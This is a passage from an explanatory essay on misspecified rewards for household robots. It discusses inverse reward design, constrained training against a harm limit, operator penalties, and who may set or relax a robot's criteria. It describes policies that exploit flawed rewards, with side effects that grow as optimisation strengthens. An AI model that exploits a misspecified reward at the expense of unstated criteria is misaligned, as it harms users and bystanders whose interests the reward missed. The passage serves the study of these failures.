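Steering and repeated retraining also make the policy more like an optimiser. If each of five rounds of selecting fast attempts raises average speed by one of its original standard deviations, and the relationship between speed and crumbs stays the same, crumbs rise by three of theirs in total. That relationship can also change between kitchens. High-rimmed plates in the laboratory might catch the crumbs from fast attempts, while the user's plates are flat.

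A policy that causes little damage now might also cause more as it improves. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes tests of nine flawed rewards in simulated environments. The researchers checked whether the true reward fell, and whether behaviour changed suddenly as the models' capacity increased. Tests of robot policies could similarly measure unmentioned criteria each time the policy or its steering becomes stronger.

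### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot can also assume that its designer may have left something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. Her training map contains no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may go straight across.

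The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the stated weights, $w^*$ is the intended weights, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. The vector $\tilde{\phi}$ contains the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward produces there, and $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the intended weights. A reward that penalises lava and one that doesn't would produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the stated reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

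The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward will cross the lava to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of several sampled rewards, so it counts lava as −5 and goes round it. They note that the same caution would make it avoid a pot of gold. The zero-shot methods described earlier lack this caution because they optimise an average reward. Ollivier notes that this changes if the training objective also includes variance.

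In simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no input that identified lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

In another test, two sensors that had always agreed about the terrain during training disagreed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to a real target, on which both sensors agreed. The robot therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of two correlated signals the designer cared about.

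Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. In an early comparison, the researchers got the best results when they measured rewards against the robot's average behaviour in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline as one way to compute a cautious policy.

Inverse reward design might lead the toast robot to protect a candle that never appeared in the training kitchen, but crumbs were there throughout training. If the robot could have avoided them, a designer who cared about crumbs would probably have chosen a reward that made it do so. The method therefore takes their absence from the reward as evidence that crumbs don't matter, which is reasonable to conclude about the designer but not about a user who arrives later.

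The method also needs a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the right one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes a prior distribution over rewards and a feasible way to update it. If crumbs don't affect any of the robot's measurements, no reward in that range can penalise them.

### Whose criteria come first?

If users can add criteria, someone has to decide who may do so and which criteria they may override. Existing systems handle this differently, mostly through their design.

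Some systems treat safety as an adjustable preference. In Hwang and colleagues' simulated houses, avoiding collisions is one of five weighted criteria. Sethuraman and colleagues treat distance from people as one of four, and a user can lower its weight to get a shorter route. In such systems, a large enough gain on one criterion can outweigh a loss on another.

Constrained training sets a limit instead:

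$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{preference}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) \le d$$

The policy $\pi$ satisfies the user's preferences as well as it can while keeping expected harm at or below $d$. A user can ask for more speed, but can't get it by exceeding that limit. SafeVLA, a system that *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites, uses constrained learning for safety.

*CATWAY*'s prompt gives the authority to the robot's operator, who sets the penalties for unsafe or forbidden actions. But even a penalty of 20 does not rule out unsafe actions. If an instruction is either acceptable or unsafe, and $q$ is the probability that it is unsafe, the expected penalty is $20q$ for executing it and $1 + q$ for asking. The robot should therefore execute whenever $q$ is below 1/19, or about 5%. An operator who finds that risk too high has to raise the penalty or add a separate rule.

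Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, the person who directs the robot must be able to change its objective or turn it off without the robot interfering. Their model has only one such person, so it doesn't cover a guest who dislikes how close the owner lets the robot come.

Protection from injury is a good candidate for a limit, because the person at risk may not be the one giving instructions. But not every criterion can be a limit, because too few samples would meet them all. If half of a policy's samples meet each of five criteria, independently of the others, only one sample in 32 meets all five, and a batch of 16 has about a 40% chance of containing one. A limit also requires a judge that can detect violations, and rough handling is harder to detect than excessive speed.

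One possible rule would let anyone nearby make a safety limit stricter, but let only the owner or manufacturer relax it. This would protect guests, although someone could make the robot useless by asking it to stay ten metres away from everybody.

The rule wouldn't settle disagreements about taste. If one resident wants a formal table setting and another a casual one, a robot that averages their scores would aim for a setting that neither wants. Li and colleagues' tests of incompatible preferences don't measure whether the robot chose the right person's preference.
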